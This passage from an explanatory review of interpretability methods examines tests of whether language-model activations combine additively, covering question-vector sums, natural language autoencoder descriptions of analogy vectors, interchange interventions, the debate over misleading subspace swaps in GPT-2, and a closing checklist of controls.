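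Beating shuffled labels is also a fairly low standard, because a prediction that uses only one factor can do it, such as predicting the vector for "Monday" when the word is "Mon". To support a claim that both factors contribute, researchers must show that the additive prediction is better than the single-factor one. Large errors are ambiguous too, as Guo and colleagues point out, because they may mean either that the concepts interact or that the researcher's list of concepts is incomplete. For example, the name of a cinema can reveal a location even when the sentence has no location label.

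### Adding the vectors of separate questions

Radouane and colleagues tested additivity by comparing a model's vector for a combined question, such as "Is X far from Y and north of Y?", with the sum of its vectors for "Is X far from Y?" and "Is X north of Y?". This test doesn't require fitting any vectors. The cosine similarities were high for the Llama and Qwen models, and lower and more variable for Mistral. Sums of two question vectors matched the combined vector better than sums of three.

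They didn't compare these cosines with those for mismatched questions. Suppose every question's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and its own part of length 1, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other question's own part. The sum of any two questions' vectors then has a cosine of 0.99 with any third question's vector. Questions about the same two places also share many words, which would raise the cosine whether or not the concepts add.

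Their other tests compared the predictions of probes trained to answer the questions from a model's activations. First, they correlated the probe's score for the right answer to a combined question with the sum of its scores for the parts. For yes-or-no questions, the average correlation across layers was 0.98 or 0.99 for Llama and Qwen, and 0.33 to 0.53 for Mistral. When they instead gave the probe the sum of the parts' vectors and compared probabilities, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.80 for Llama and Qwen, and at most 0.23 for Mistral.

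These results are better evidence than the cosines, but scores can correlate highly even when the probes answer poorly. On multiple-choice questions, the scores' correlations were 0.85 to 0.88 in Llama and Qwen, although the probes were right only 35 to 39 per cent of the time and guessing would give 33 per cent. The combined question and its parts had the same three options, so a preference for certain options could produce much of the agreement.

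### Describing a predicted vector in words

Another way to test a predicted vector is to translate it into text. One part of a natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the descriptions follow vector arithmetic, using four Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

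They used about 30,000 analogies of the "king − man + woman" type. For each one, they added and subtracted the activations of the three given words and had the autoencoder describe the result four times. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the target word, such as "queen". Almost none mentioned the subtracted word, even though it is closely related to one of the added words. One added word appeared in 27 to 34 per cent of descriptions and the other in 45 to 78 per cent.

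The description might name "queen" only because it first mentions "king" or "woman" and then moves on to a related word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, among descriptions that mentioned neither added word, 91 to 95 per cent named the target. In analogies where the activation for "woman" alone never led to a description containing "queen", the combined vector still produced the target in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions. When they took the activations from later tokens in the prompt, both results held only for the largest model.

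These controls make it unlikely that the target comes from just one of the input words. But the result doesn't measure how close the combined vector is to the real vector for "queen". The description only has to contain the right word, and the method rescales every vector to the same length, so it ignores errors in length. The descriptions are also written by a trained network, which might detect the pieces of the analogy and complete it. The description also doesn't show that the original model would treat the combined vector as "queen".

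### Swapping one factor

A swap tests the model's own response. In a linear swap, researchers choose a matrix P that keeps the part of an activation that represents the day. To turn "Mon" into "Fri", they can take the day from "Friday" and everything else from "Mon":

new vector = P·v(Friday) + (I − P)·v(Mon)

Here I is the identity matrix. Gould and colleagues recombined indexes and domains in the same way. If such a swap produces the exact vector for the intended word, whichever words supply the two parts, the vectors must be additive, with the first term depending only on the day and the second only on the form.

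Researchers usually judge a swap by the model's output instead. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the output matches the prediction. This is a looser test of the geometry, because the new vector doesn't have to equal a real one, but it also tests how the model's later layers use the vector. Gould and colleagues' recombined tokens show why decoding alone isn't enough, since every held-out pair decoded correctly but some failed in the successor head. A swap should also leave other behaviour unchanged, which RAVEL measures with its isolation score.

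### When a successful swap is misleading

A swap can change the output in the expected way without using the model's normal mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on an input of 1, but replace the value along the direction halfway between the first two units with its value for an input of 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The value along this direction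 differs between the two inputs because of the first unit, and replacing it changes the output through the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. Each test sentence names two people, repeats one name and stops where the other should come next. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", the next word should be "Mary". To predict it, the model uses the repeated name's position in the first part of the sentence. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction for this position, first inside a feed-forward layer and then in the residual stream. Swapping the position information along this direction should make the model choose the wrong name.

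The first column of figures gives the percentage of GPT-2's preference for the right name that the swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name, on average, after the swap.

| Part swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Fitted direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
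| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The fitted direction in the feed-forward layer had a much larger effect than the whole activation, which is a warning sign that the direction may be misleading. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't change the layer's output. At least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on that output, so many misleading directions are possible. They argue that the residual stream is less vulnerable to this problem.

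Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a useful direction often includes a part that later steps ignore, because the inputs vary along that part too. In the small network, they removed the ignored part of the third unit's direction, which everyone agrees is a good one. They calculated that swapping what remained changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

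That calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length. A swap along a single direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and if we rescale the remaining vector to that length, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction gives the same result because only one direction in this network's hidden layer affects the output. The network is therefore too small for this test to tell good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have hundreds of directions that affect the output, so the test is more informative there.

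Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. They see a swap that changes only 4 per cent of the answers as a failure to find the position at all. By comparison, their own fitted direction in the residual stream was about 70 per cent accurate. They also note that the other measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the swap has removed about half the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components may each contribute part of a signal. If swapping each of three components removes half the preference, swapping all three together would change the answer.

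In a separate experiment on stored facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for that pair, and that DAS should use many examples for training and different ones for testing. This would rule out many accidental successes, but not the case in the small network, where the misleading direction works for every input. Researchers therefore also need to check how the swap reaches the output.

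### Why the choice of map matters

Researchers often explain a network by matching parts of its activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm, then testing the match with swaps. DAS assumes that a factor occupies a linear subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement and proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

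A flexible enough map can make vectors appear factored when they are not. Suppose the 14 day vectors are all different but otherwise random. A lookup table can translate each vector into a day and a form, let the researcher replace the day, and then return the real vector for the new combination. Every swap works perfectly, although the factored structure comes entirely from the table.

Requiring the map to be linear prevents this, because exact linear swaps are possible only if the vectors are additive. But some real representations may not be linear, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for greater accuracy. Testing on new combinations is a partial check, because a lookup table has no entries for them. But a more flexible map could learn the algorithm from the training examples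 and apply it to new ones, so success on new combinations doesn't show whether the model or the map implements the algorithm.

### Controls that a sound study reports

- **Untrained network:** the same probes and fits on a copy of the model with random weights.
- **Chance level of the fit:** the number of free vectors, and the R-squared that random vectors would give for the same table.
- **Held-out combinations:** the prediction error for pairings left out of the fit, compared with shuffled labels and with a prediction that omits one of the factors.
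- **Missing and linked values:** which combinations the data lack, and which properties always change together.
- **Side effects of swaps:** how often the target behaviour changes and how often other behaviour stays the same, on examples that played no part in choosing the direction.
- **Comparison swaps:** the effects of swapping the wrong factor, random or rotated directions, and the whole activation.
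- **Route to the output:** the effect that remains after removing any part of the direction that later steps ignore.
- **Flexibility of the map:** the kind of map allowed, and how well it does on a network that hasn't learned the task.
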